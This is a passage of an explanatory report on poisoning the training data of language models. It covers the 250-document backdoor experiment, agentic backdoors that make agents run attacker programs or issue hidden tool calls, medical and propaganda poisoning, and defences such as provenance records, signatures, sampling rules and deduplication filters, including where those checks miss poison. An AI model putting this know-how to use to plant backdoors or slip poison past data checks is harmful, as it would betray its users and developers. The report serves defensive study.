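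Attackers can also poison the feedback used in training. Developers often train a separate reward model on people's judgements of which answer is better, then use it to score the main model's answers during reinforcement learning. Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr showed in 2023 that poisoned judgements can plant a backdoor through the reward model. The attacker could be a paid rater or, where a company trains on feedback from the public, a user with many accounts. A company knows who its paid raters are and can compare their work with other people's, but it has no such checks on people who publish anonymous web pages.

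### The 250-document experiment

In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs*, the largest experiment on poisoned pretraining up to that time. Earlier work had usually assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the data, often 0.1%, which for a large model is a huge amount of text. The researchers suspected that the number of poisoned documents mattered more, and they designed the experiment to separate the effects of number and percentage.

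The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. The training sets therefore ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each set at random positions. They ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

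The backdoor was deliberately simple. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then gibberish, so that a model would learn to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. Such a backdoor has little use beyond making a model fail on certain pages, but researchers can measure it during pretraining, before the model has learned to answer questions.

They measured it by perplexity, which shows how unpredictable a text is. If a model gives the *N* tokens of a text the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the perplexity is

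exp(−(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ)/*N*).

A perplexity of 20 means the model was, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. The researchers had each model continue 300 pieces of text with and without the trigger. When the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the output was visibly worse.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, and the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The backdoor worked about as well in the largest model even though the poisoned share of its training text was more than 20 times smaller. Under the older assumption that an attacker must poison 0.1% of the training text, the largest model would have required about 155,000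 documents of the same length.

### Why the count matters more than the percentage

This is because clean text hardly ever contains the trigger. Extra clean messages did not change the score of "quillfern" in the spam filter for a similar reason. Larger models also tend to learn more from each example, which may offset any dilution.

The researchers checked this with a different backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. They resumed pretraining Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from the halfway point and varied the share of poison from 0.1% to 5%. Models that had seen the same number of poisoned samples had similar success rates, whatever the share. The poison was less efficient when a lot of it was in the same batch, the group of samples used for a single adjustment of the weights. The researchers suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate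 adjustments to learn the behaviour.

Fine-tuning gave much the same result. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests but to comply when they contained a trigger. They increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 samples, and the number of poisoned samples still largely determined whether the attack worked. One formula that fits these runs is

success rate = 0.86 × *n*^(−0.86^*β*),

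where *n* is the size of the dataset and *β* the number of poisoned samples. For a success rate of 80%, it gives about 30 poisoned samples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. The researchers warn that other formulas would fit about as well, so the exact numbers don't mean much, but the lack of dilution is clear.

When the German test was repeated on GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, the attack reached 80% success with between 50 and 90 poisoned samples at all three dataset sizes. The learning rate, which controls how far each batch moves the weights, mattered more than the amount of clean data. Raising it sixteenfold cut the number of poisoned samples needed from 90 to 20.

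Percentages can still matter. An attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything has to compete with all the clean text, so the share of poison is probably the more useful measure there. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) therefore sets the dose as a proportion of tokens and scores the models on clean text.

### What more clean training does

In the Pythia experiments, further training on clean text weakened backdoors slowly. The German backdoor was weaker after at least 1,700 such batches, and how much it weakened depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poison. In another test, they gave the model five batches made up entirely of poisoned text near the end of a 143,000-batch run, and the backdoor still worked some of the time when the run finished.

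More clean training would also have made a tester less likely to set off the backdoor by accident. Straight after poisoning, the model sometimes switched to German in response to a string that merely resembled the trigger. It soon stopped doing this as training went on, while the real trigger continued to work.

Training aimed at the bad behaviour worked much better. The researchers trained a poisoned GPT-3.5 Turbo on about 100 German questions with English answers, and the backdoor's success rate fell below 30%. With 2,000 such examples, the rate for Pythia fell almost to zero. The examples did not contain the trigger, so a developer could use this method without knowing it. But the researchers knew that the problem was answers in German, and a real developer may not know what the hidden behaviour is. Safety training has a better chance against a backdoor that makes a model answer harmful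 requests, since it already teaches the model to refuse them.

Anthropic's summary of the study describes several limits. The backdoors were simple and did little harm. The largest model had 13 billion parameters, and it was unclear whether the pattern would hold for larger models or more complicated behaviour, such as writing insecure code. The study also did not show that a backdoor could survive the full training that turns a pretrained model into a product. Needing only 250 documents may also help attackers less than it seems, because their main difficulty has always been getting material into the training set. An attacker who could guarantee that one page would be included could simply make that page longer.

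### More complicated backdoors

Two experiments from autumn 2026 tested behaviour that would be useful to an attacker. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model. The backdoor made an AI agent issue hidden tool calls, which are instructions to other software. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data, but many more were needed. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced a working backdoor, and success became common only at about 1,000. Using 750 examples did not work reliably even when they made up 49% of the data.

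There was also an upper limit on the share of poisoned examples. The clean examples taught the model to behave normally without the trigger, and if poisoned examples outnumbered them, the poisoned behaviour stopped being hidden. A contractor who supplied most of a small dataset could therefore expose the attack by poisoning too many examples.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, followed a backdoor from pretraining to a finished agent. They trained models with up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that type commands into a computer. The hidden behaviour was to download and run a program from an address the attacker controls. One trigger was a file path containing a company's name, which could easily turn up in a user's request. The other was a rare string that the attacker would have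 to place where the agent would read it.

Here are the results for the largest model after all its clean training. At the highest dose, poison made up 0.1% of the tokens.

| Trigger | Poisoned documents | Prompts with at least one success in 32 tries | Success per try |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| File path | About 500,000 | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| Rare string | About 500,000 | 10.5% | 1.8% |
| Rare string | 50,000 | 0.8% | 0.04% |
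| Rare string | 2,500 | 1.4% | 0.07% |
| File path | 250 | 0% | 0% |

The 92.7% figure is a fair measure of the danger if an agent meets the trigger repeatedly, but a single attempt succeeded only about half the time. The attack also took roughly half a million documents. With 250, it failed in all five of Hu and colleagues' runs, which covered three model sizes.

This does not quite contradict the earlier study. Hu and colleagues' documents were only about 200 tokens each, so 250 of them contained about 50,000 tokens of poison. But 2,500 of them contained about 500,000, slightly more than the amount that worked in the gibberish experiment, and the result was still very weak. Running a particular command is harder to learn than producing gibberish, and the backdoor also had to survive the later training.

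The count did not predict success very well here, either. With 50,000 documents and the rare string, the backdoor worked on 0.6% of prompts in the smallest model, 20.8% in the middle one and 0.8% in the largest. Each figure comes from a single run, and even at the highest dose, the largest model's results ranged from 3.8% to 20.0% across runs that differed only in their random starting point. A developer should not assume that poison does nothing below 250 documents, or below any other number.

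At the 0.1% dose, larger models were more vulnerable on average. Hu and colleagues expect the danger to be at least as great in the biggest commercial models, which are far larger than any model in these pretraining experiments. Their worry is reasonable, but results from three model sizes are limited evidence for a forecast.

### False claims that need no trigger

If an attacker wants a model to give false answers about a vaccine without relying on a rare trigger, the poisoned text has to compete with the accurate text about vaccines in the training data. The amount of clean data, or at least of clean data on the same subject, should therefore matter more than it does for attacks that use a rare trigger.

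In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025), Alber, Yang and colleagues simulated an attack on The Pile, a public collection of training text, by replacing a small part of it with medical misinformation. Replacing as little as 0.001% of the training data significantly increased the risk of medical harm, according to NYU Langone, the medical centre where some of the researchers work.

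In a training set of 100 billion tokens, a share of 0.001% would be a million tokens, more than twice as much as the 250 gibberish documents. Some subjects have much less clean text to outweigh the poison. In counts that Alber and colleagues published with the article, depression, strokes and blood pressure were among the most common medical terms in The Pile, while the names of particular medicines were among the rarest. A false claim about an obscure drug would probably need much less poisoned text than one about blood pressure.

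As a defence, the researchers proposed checking the model's answers against a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of established links between drugs, diseases and other medical concepts. *Don't Trust Doctor LLM*, an article on the site Hackster, reports that this could catch around nine-tenths of the harmful content. The check works regardless of how the error got into the model, but it needs a reliable database of the subject, which most subjects outside medicine lack.

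Graf and colleagues pretrained models on data that included comments favouring one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault, and measured how often the models preferred the favoured name. In their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, this rate rose from 52.5% to 63.7% when the comments made up 0.001% of the tokens, and only to 71.5% when they made up 0.1%. After fine-tuning on clean data, the gap between poisoned and unpoisoned models shrank to two or three percentage points at both levels of poisoning.

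Fine-tuning removed more of the effect from the larger models than from the smaller ones, which is the opposite of what Hu and colleagues found. The kind of behaviour implanted may explain the difference. Clean fine-tuning changes how a model answers ordinary questions, which could easily weaken a slight preference for one car maker, but it doesn't specifically train the model to unlearn a command that only comes up with certain file paths. If so, finding that fine-tuning has removed a bias would not show that it has removed a backdoor too.

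### Has a real campaign reached training?

The best-known suspected source of poisoned material is Pravda, a Moscow-based network of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* puts its output at more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. Few people seem to read them. The Decoder, a technology news site, found that one Pravda site had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the American Sunlight Project warned in February 2025 that the network appeared to be aimed at chatbots instead of people, a tactic the group called "LLM grooming".

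The following month NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread. It reported that the chatbots repeated the false claims in 33% of their answers. Much of the coverage described this as an attack on training, including Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) in its headline. But the NewsGuard sentence that Meduza quotes is about the chatbots' "retrieved data", which would mean retrieval rather than training.

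In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) ran their own test and got a much lower figure. In April 2025 they asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions, each four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim. Pravda sites appeared as a source in 34 answers (8%), and only four of those used the site to support the falsehood.

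Almost all the citations came in reply to very specific questions about topics that hardly anyone except Pravda had covered, such as the details of supposed biological laboratories in Armenia. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that these were data voids, subjects with few good sources, and that the chatbots used what they could find. They also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions, for choosing obscure ones meant to get past safety filters, and for counting answers that mentioned a claim only to flag it as disinformation.

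Those are serious criticisms. The 5% figure is probably closer to what an ordinary user would have met at the time, and may still be too high, because the questions came from known false stories. But the study is better evidence of how common the problem was than of whether anyone caused it deliberately. A propagandist trying to influence chatbots would do well to pick subjects nobody else writes about, so finding the citations in data voids does not rule out grooming. Lawfare, a site on law and national security, argues that some failures come from gaps in coverage and others from deliberate seeding.

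The study also cannot show whether the chatbots learned false claims in training. All four could search the web, so a citation shows only that a search returned the site. A model that had learned a false claim in training could repeat it without citing anything. In the Harvard test, 17 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim did so without using a Pravda site. Those claims may have come from other websites or from the model's weights, and the researchers' method could not distinguish between these sources.

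Some of Pravda's text may well have entered training sets, since the articles are on the open web. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) also found links to the network among Wikipedia's sources, which might carry its claims into text that developers trust more. But deduplication would remove many articles that copy others. The success of the 250 documents also doesn't imply that the network's 3.6 million articles succeeded. Those documents taught a model to react to a string that appeared almost nowhere else in its training data, whereas claims about the war in Ukraine compete with an enormous amount of other reporting.

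A better test would ask the same questions with web search switched off. Any false claim that still appeared would have to come from the model itself, although the model might have learned it from the Russian state media that Pravda copies.

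## Checking sources and files before data is accepted

Developers can screen training data before anyone reads the text. For example, they can refuse to collect anything from the Pravda network's about 150 websites, ask a supplier to vouch for a dataset, or test whether a file has changed since its publisher released it.

The main official description of these checks is *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with the FBI, the cybersecurity agency CISA and counterparts in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It is mainly for organisations that use AI in their daily work, such as defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure. Much of it covers ordinary data security, including encryption and access control. The agencies also suggest adding clean training data to outnumber a small number of poisoned samples, so that the model "forgets"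 them, but the 250-document study found five months later that extra clean data made little difference to a backdoor.

### Lists of allowed and blocked sources

Developers can screen web pages by source, either rejecting pages from sites on a blocklist or accepting only pages from sites on an allowlist. A blocklist excludes only sites that somebody has already found to be bad, so an attacker can avoid it by registering a new domain. Text from a blocked site can also get through if another site copies or quotes it.

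An allowlist is better at keeping out unknown sites, but nobody can vet the tens of millions of hosts in a Common Crawl archive. Reputable sites may also carry unvetted content, such as strangers' comments on a news site, and their domains may expire and pass to new owners.

*Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), issued by TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, bars developers from training on information that China blocks under its cybersecurity laws. This makes the country's internet censorship a blocklist for training data. Because governments may block sites for reasons that have little to do with poisoning, the rule would exclude a poisoned page only by coincidence.

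The American-led guidance is not quite consistent about source lists. The NSA and its partners advise organisations to use only authoritative sources where possible. But for crawled web pages, they call decisions about which domains to trust "ad-hoc and insufficient", as Carlini and colleagues had earlier in similar words. The agencies prefer to look for consensus. For example, a developer might accept a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites, so that an attacker would have to poison many sites instead of one.

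Agreement between sites is good evidence only if the sites are independent, and Pravda's sites are not. A rule that required such agreement would also discard much of what makes the web useful, such as a specialist's page about a rare disease that nobody else has described.

As a last resort, the agencies advise organisations that cannot properly check web-crawled data not to use it until some kind of trust infrastructure exists. A hospital fine-tuning a model on its own records can follow that advice, but a small developer pretraining a language model probably can't, because no other source of text is as large.

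### Contracts and certificates

The agencies advise developers who buy data to consider requiring the seller to certify formally that a dataset is free from "known compromised data". The word "known" makes this certification much weaker, because a supplier who has never looked for poison can honestly sign it. The agencies want a stronger statement from curators, the people who assemble public datasets. Curators should state that, to the best of their ability, the dataset contained no malicious or inaccurate material when it was published. Without the qualification "to the best of their ability", no curator could honestly sign such a statement about billions of web pages.

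China has firmer rules for purchased data. The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (GB/T 45654-2025) is a recommended standard that supports the official registration of AI services and took effect on 1 November 2025. Under the standard, a company that buys training data needs a valid contract and the seller's commitments about the data's source, quality and safety, with supporting material. The company must review all of this and may not use the data if the seller can't provide it.

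An assessor following the standard's suggested method picks at least 10% of the purchase records and looks for the contract, the commitments and evidence of the review. This check only shows that the documents exist. A contract may let the buyer sue and gives the seller a reason to supervise its staff, but it does not remove poisoned samples from the data.

More usefully, the agencies also ask suppliers to describe how they filter their data and to provide evidence, such as test results, that the filtering works. They concede that filtering at web scale is "a best-effort endeavor" and that prescribing exact methods is impractical. Two suppliers could therefore sign the same certificate after doing very different amounts of work.

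### Provenance records

A provenance record shows where a piece of data came from and who has changed it. The agencies recommend keeping these records in a signed, append-only ledger, a database that lets people add entries but not alter old ones. If somebody permanently crops a picture, the cropped version goes in as a new entry with a note of the change. Before each training run, the developer checks the database's certificate. If the check fails, the developer stops the run and audits the database.

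The Standardization Administration of China's *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data* (2024), a draft companion to GB/T 45654, lists data poisoning as a risk and proposes recording the source of every sample. The record for a sample from a website would include its web address, and the record for a sample from another organisation's dataset would include the names of the dataset and the organisation. For text from a user, it would include the user's identification number, and for AI-generated text used in fine-tuning, the version of the model that produced it.

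These records are most useful after somebody discovers an attack. If one page from a site turns out to be poisoned, the developer can find everything else from that site and remove it before the next training run. Without records, the developer would have to search the whole collection for similar text, and might miss pages where the attacker had varied the wording.

An accurate record of a sample's source can still mislead. If an attacker plants a comment on a newspaper's website, the record gives the newspaper's address. Content Credentials, which are signed notes attached to a picture or video, show its origin and any edits. The agencies acknowledge that these notes provide context, but that a viewer can't tell from them alone whether the content is true.

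### Fingerprints

A cryptographic hash, or fingerprint, is a short string of characters that a program computes from a file. SHA-256, a common method, produces 64 characters for a file of any size. Changing one letter in the file produces a very different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same string.

To protect a list of images, the curator computes a fingerprint for each picture when adding it. Anyone who downloads the picture later computes the fingerprint again and discards the picture if the fingerprints don't match. An attacker who buys an expired domain can still serve a new picture from the old address, but nobody who uses the check will train on it.

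Checking downloaded files against their published fingerprints stops split-view poisoning completely, provided that people run the check. PubFig and FaceScrub, two older collections of faces, already came with fingerprints, but Carlini and colleagues found that only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset verified them. They added a verification option to img2dataset, the program behind 75% of the download requests that reached the domains they had bought.

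A fingerprint check also rejects files with harmless changes, which are far more common than attacks. Carlini and colleagues had the original files from a list of 3.3 million captioned images that researchers downloaded in 2018. In 2023, 2.9 million of the images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original fingerprints. A strict check would have rejected the other 1.8 million, or 62% of those still online. Probably very few of these were poisoned, since website owners often resize, crop and recompress images.

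A perceptual hash is a looser fingerprint that stays the same when a picture changes slightly. Using one would keep most of the harmless pictures, but Carlini and colleagues don't think it would meaningfully prevent poisoning, because attackers can adjust a poisoned picture so that it passes the check.

Even a strict fingerprint shows only that a file hasn't changed since the fingerprint was computed. If a dataset already contains 250 poisoned documents at that point, those documents will match in every later download. If a domain expires before the dataset comes out, as happened with COYO-700M, a publisher who computes fingerprints on the day of release may record an attacker's picture as the original. Ordinary crawled pages usually have no trusted original to compare with, because web pages change constantly and the crawler takes whatever it finds.

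### Signed datasets

An attacker who breaks into a publisher's website can replace both a file and the fingerprint next to it. A digital signature guards against this. Only someone with the publisher's secret key can compute a valid signature for the file, but anyone can check it with the matching public key. The agencies recommend that publishers sign the original dataset and that anyone who revises it sign the new version. They also recommend signature methods that a future quantum computer could not break.

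Hugging Face, a widely used host for AI models and datasets, offers a way to check who changed a file. It stores files with Git, software that keeps a history of every change but lets people enter any name as the author. Hugging Face's *Signing commits with GPG* suggests testing this by making a change under Elon Musk's name. Users who register a public key can sign their changes, which the site marks "Verified" if it can confirm the signature and "Unverified" if it can't. Signing is optional, so the lack of a mark doesn't suggest that anything is wrong.

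A valid signature proves only that someone with the key approved exactly this version of the data. That person may have stolen the key, may not have read the data, or may be dishonest. A contractor can sign a poisoned dataset as easily as a clean one, although the developer would then know whose work it was.

Signatures also don't stop a dishonest publisher from signing different versions for different users. Carlini and colleagues suggest a public log of dataset lists and their fingerprints, like those kept for website security certificates. Users could then confirm that they had all received the same list.

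### Copying editable sites at unpredictable times

Carlini and colleagues proposed two remedies against attackers who edit a Wikipedia article just before the site copies it.

The first is to copy the articles in random order. Volunteers took 2.5 hours on average to undo vandalism on the English edition. If the copying is spread over 24 hours, an attacker who can't predict when a given article's turn will come has roughly a one-in-ten chance that the bad edit is still there at the right moment. The protected share of articles is

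1 − 2.5/24 ≈ 0.90.

An attacker with many accounts could keep restoring the edit, which would reduce this figure.

The second remedy is to hold each copy back for a while and apply any corrections that trusted moderators make in the meantime. Extending the wait from five minutes to a day would let volunteers catch 90% of bad edits in time, up from 50%. This seems the better remedy, because it still works if the attacker correctly guesses when the copy will be made. The NSA and its partners recommended both remedies in May 2025, when they still described Wikipedia's copies as being made at known times.

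Both remedies give volunteers more time to find a bad edit, but neither proves that anyone has looked. Articles that few people watch and editions in languages with few moderators remain exposed. An edit that looks right to a human reader will also stay in place, however long the copy is delayed.

### Vetting contributors and labellers

Developers can choose who writes and labels their fine-tuning data. Under GB/T 45654, companies must train and test their labellers, authorise only those who pass, and retest them periodically. The person who labels an item may not also review it. In 2024, TC260 also told companies to give labellers enough time for each task, but the 2025 standard dropped this requirement. The National Data Administration's *Implementation Plan for the Initiative to Promote the Construction of High-Quality Industrial Datasets* (2026), a draft released for comment in April,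 proposes certifying and registering expert labellers for specialised data.

The tests for labellers cover the law, the labelling rules, the software and the ability to recognise risky content. They measure competence, so a competent saboteur would pass them. Separating labelling from review does more to prevent sabotage, because a dishonest labeller then needs either an accomplice or poison that looks right to an honest reviewer, as clean-label poison does.

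The amount of review depends on the purpose of the data. For labels that teach a model to perform a task, reviewers check a sample from each batch by hand. The company has the batch relabelled if they find mistakes and discards it if they find illegal content. For labels that teach a model to behave safely, a reviewer has to approve every item.

Random samples work much better on a contractor's batch than on web text, because the batch is small. If a contractor delivers 5,000 examples and 100 are poisoned, a random sample of 200 has about a 98% chance of containing at least one poisoned example, though the reviewer still has to recognise it.

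The agencies tell organisations to protect data against insiders and intruders from the moment it arrives, because vetting outsiders is of little use if any employee can change the files afterwards.

### What dataset hosts check

Many developers download datasets from a host instead of collecting their own. Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* explains that the site runs every file through ClamAV, a malware scanner, whenever somebody changes a repository. Cisco has announced that it will scan all public files there with an updated version of ClamAV.

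Hugging Face's *2024 Security Feature Highlights* (2024) describes two further scans. One looks for malicious code in pickle files, a Python format that can run commands when a program opens it. The other looks for passwords and access keys that users have uploaded, usually by mistake. If the site finds a malicious file, it puts a warning on the repository and advises the owner to remove the file. A file with no badge may still be waiting for its scan or may have failed to scan.

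Since October 2025 Hugging Face has also shown results from VirusTotal, a file-scanning service, for datasets as well as models. VirusTotal's announcement (2025) mentioned data poisoning and hidden backdoors among the threats to AI, but the tools it listed inspect code and file formats. A poisoned training document is ordinary text with nothing in it to run, so a dataset containing 250 of them would normally pass all these scans. The scanners are designed to protect the computer of the person who downloads the file, but a user may mistake an "ok" badge for a verdict on the content.

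### China's sampling rules

The Chinese rules require companies to sample the content itself, as well as checking files and paperwork. TC260 set the numbers for this sampling in its 2024 document, TC260-003, and the 2025 standard kept them with some changes. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Baidu helped draft the 2025 standard.

Before collecting data from a source, which may be a domain, a supplier or an open dataset, a company must examine a random sample of the source's content. If more than 5% is "illegal and unhealthy", the company may not collect from that source. It must sample again after collection, and if more than 5% of that sample is illegal and unhealthy, it may not train on the data. The second check could catch a source that has changed since the first.

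"Illegal and unhealthy" covers 29 kinds of content, including incitement to subvert the state, pornography, false and harmful information, discrimination, copyright infringement and breaches of privacy, but not poisoning. An invented medical claim might count as false and harmful information, but a harmless-looking sentence containing a trigger would not. The threshold is also high enough that a company could still use a 5,000-page website after identifying all 250 poisoned pages on it, because they make up exactly 5% of the site.

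Companies also check samples from the full set of training data, once by hand and once with software that uses keywords and classifiers. An item passes if it contains none of the listed risks.

| Check | TC260-003 (2024) | GB/T 45654-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Company rejects a source if bad content exceeds | 5%, before or after collection | 5%, before or after collection |
| Sample checked by hand | At least 4,000 items from all training data | At least 4,000 items for each type of data, such as text or images |
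| Pass rate for that sample | At least 96% | At least 96% |
| Sample checked by software | At least 10% of all training data | At least 10% of each type of data |
| Pass rate for that sample | At least 98% | At least 98% |
| Status of the two samples | Requirement | Method in an appendix "for reference" |

The 2025 version is stricter in one way, because a company that trains on both text and images now has to check 4,000 items of each by hand. But the numbers are now in a reference appendix, which makes them look less binding.

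### The chance of finding 250 documents

The largest model in the 250-document study trained on 260 billion tokens. At an assumed 1,000 tokens per document, that is 260 million documents, of which 250 are poisoned. The chance that a random sample of 4,000 contains at least one of them is

1 − (1 − 250/260,000,000)^4,000 ≈ 0.0038,

or about 0.4%. In more than 99 cases out of 100, the people checking the sample would not see a single poisoned document. They would need to read about 720,000 documents for an even chance of meeting one, and about 3.1 million for a 95% chance. At a minute per document, 3.1 million would take one person about 26 years of full-time work.

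Even if reviewers happened to draw a poisoned document and recognised it, the training data would still pass, because a 96% pass rate allows 160 bad items in a sample of 4,000. Poison alone would probably cause a failure only if it made up more than 4% of the data, which is over 10 million documents.

The software check covers far more text, a tenth of the data or 26 million documents. On average, these would include 25 of the 250 poisoned documents. But the software looks only for the listed risks, and the poisoned documents may not contain any of them. Even if it flagged all 25, they would be about one in a million of the documents checked, and the rule allows one in fifty.

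Checking 4,000 items by hand is a good way to estimate how common bad content is. If 3% of the data is bad, the sample will almost always pass, and if 5% is bad, it will fail more than 99% of the time. This is true whether the company has a million documents or a billion. But the rule is not designed to find rare content. Even if all 4,000 items were clean, the company could be 95% confident only that fewer than about 195,000 of its 260 million documents were bad. GB/T 45654 does not seem to rely on sampling to find backdoors, since a separate clause requires companies to inspect their models for them regularly.

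## Filtering text during preprocessing

Preprocessing software goes through an entire web collection, while a reviewer who reads 4,000 items sees only a tiny part of it. Developers wrote this software to make models better at ordinary tasks by removing menus, spam, gibberish and duplicates. It may also remove poisoned text, though usually as a side effect.

### A thousand pages in the Olmo 3 filters

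Ettinger and colleagues report how many pages each step removed when they prepared web text for Olmo 3. The table applies their figures to a batch of 1,000 pages. The last three shares come from the document counts after each step.

| Step | What it removes | Share of the original pages | Pages left |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Addresses | Sites on blocklists, addresses with banned words | 0.9% | 991 |
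| Length | Very short and very long pages | 40.4% | 587 |
| Symbols | Pages with too few letters and digits | 22.1% | 366 |
| Repetition | Pages that keep repeating themselves | 12.5% | 241 |
| Stock lines | Lines such as "items in cart", and pages with little else | 2.8% | 213 |
| Language | Pages not in English | 2.4% | 188 |
| Sentences | Pages with many odd sentences, for example full of capitals | 3.7% | 152 |
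| Exact copies | All but one copy of each page | 10.2% | 50 |
| Near-copies | All but one version of each page | 1.2% | 38 |
| Repeated passages | Mostly parts of pages | Under 0.1% | 38 |

Each step processes only the documents that earlier steps kept, so the shares would change if the steps ran in a different order. The quality classifiers and the steps before deduplication together cost about $11,300 in computing for 252.6 billion documents, or roughly a dollar for every 22 million pages. Any method that analyzes the meaning of a page has to compete with that price.

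### Addresses and format

The address filter blocks known spam and pornography sites, for the most part, and removes very little text. In *FLUX* (2026), a newer pipeline with 13 stages, the domain blocklist removed 0.26% of the tokens.

The format rules catch the crudest poisoned text. A page of random characters will probably fail the symbol test, and a page that repeats one slogan hundreds of times will fail the repetition test. But a well-written page of ordinary length will pass whether or not its claims are true.

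The way developers choose these rules is unlikely to produce a good poison filter by accident. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) describe in *The FineWeb Datasets* how they chose rules for FineWeb, a public collection of 15 trillion tokens. They computed more than 50 statistics for a better and a worse set of pages, used the differences to pick 16 possible rules, and trained small models on text filtered by each rule. They kept the three rules that raised benchmark scores the most, which together removed about 22% of the tokens. One drops pages where few lines end in punctuation. But a backdoor hardly affects benchmark scores, so a rule that removed every poisoned document and nothing else would have shown almost no benefit in these tests.

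The Olmo 3 filters treated the comments that Graf and colleagues planted much like the originals. Of the pages whose comments came through text extraction, 5.5% passed the filters with planted comments and 7.2% with the original ones. The filters evaluate whole pages, and a short comment is a small part of most pages. One planted comment that passed every filter said that gravity does not exist in Australia. Its page got a quality score of about 0.003, above the threshold of 0.00001 for that topic.

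Graf and colleagues suggest either deleting comments or filtering them more strictly than the main text. Developers could also compare two crawls of the same page and examine more closely any text that visitors added in between. Deleting comments is the simplest of these options and would prevent poisoning through any comment the software recognised, but models would lose a lot of useful discussion.

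### Near-copies and the formula behind them

Exact copies are easy to find because they have the same fingerprint. Near-copies are harder to find, and comparing every pair is infeasible with billions of pages, so most pipelines use a shortcut called MinHash.

The software cuts each document into overlapping runs of, say, five words. The similarity *s* of two documents is the number of distinct runs they share divided by the number that occur in either. A hash function turns each run into a number that looks random, and the software records only the smallest one for each document. The smallest number across both documents is equally likely to belong to any of their runs. The two documents have the same minimum only if that run is one they share, which happens with probability *s*.

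FineWeb repeats this with 112 hash functions, in 14 groups of eight, and treats two documents as duplicates if all eight minimums agree in at least one group. The chance that all eight agree in a given group is *s*⁸. The chance that this happens in none of the 14 groups is (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴. In general, with *b* groups of *r* hashes, the chance of a match is

1 − (1 − *s*^*r*)^*b*.

| Similarity of two documents | Chance that FineWeb's settings match them |
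|---:|---:|
| 0.30 | 0.1% |
| 0.50 | 5% |
| 0.75 | 77% |
| 0.80 | 92% |
| 0.85 | 98.8% |

*FineWeb2* (2025), which extends the collection to other languages, uses the same settings. The Olmo 3 team used 26 groups of 11 hashes, which gives two documents about a 90% chance of matching at a similarity of 0.8 and a 1% chance at 0.5. It then computed the true similarity of the matched documents to avoid removing pages that had matched by chance.

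MinHash can catch articles mass-produced from a template. Suppose two 400-word articles differ in ten separate words, such as the names of the product and the town. Each article has 396 runs of five words. If the ten words are well spaced, each changes five runs, so the articles share 346 of the 446 different runs across both. Their similarity is 0.78, and the chance of a match is about 86%. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) reports that MinHash is particularly good at finding templated text, including licences that differ only in the names and filler that marketers repeat across websites to attract search engines.

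Articles written from looser templates can also be filtered out if the batch is large. In a batch of 250 articles with a similarity of 0.5 to each other, the average article would match about 13 others. FineWeb's software puts linked matches in one group (if A matches B and B matches C, all three are grouped) and keeps one document per group, so it would probably remove a good part of the batch.

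Separately written articles share few runs of five words, even if they all make the same claim about the same wristband. Fewer than one in a thousand pairs with a similarity of 0.3 would match. Language models can now write such articles cheaply, so removing near-copies protects much better against the old kind of web spam than against the new. It also did not reduce the number of planted comments in Graf and colleagues' test, presumably because the surrounding pages were all different.

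Developers also choose not to remove every copy. Penedo and colleagues first deduplicated all 96 of their crawls together, which left 4 trillion tokens, and found the result hardly better to train on than the text with duplicates. In one old crawl, the tenth of the text they kept was worse than the nine-tenths they removed, with more advertisements and lists of keywords. So for FineWeb they deduplicated each crawl separately and kept 20 trillion tokens. A poisoned page that stays online for years can therefore enter FineWeb once per crawl. The Olmo 3 team removed exact copies from the whole collection but looked for near-copies only within each of 32 portions, so up to 32 versions of the same article could remain. These extra copies make no difference to a model's general ability, but they could matter if a few hundred documents are enough for a backdoor.

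### Quality and toxicity classifiers

The remaining 38 pages go to a classifier, a small program that has learned to score text from examples. For Olmo 3, the good examples were answers to instructions, plain-language explanations from an online forum, and conversations with AI assistants. The bad examples were a sample of general web text. The score therefore measures how much a page resembles a helpful answer. In one of its sampling schemes, the team discards the lowest-scoring 40% of pages.

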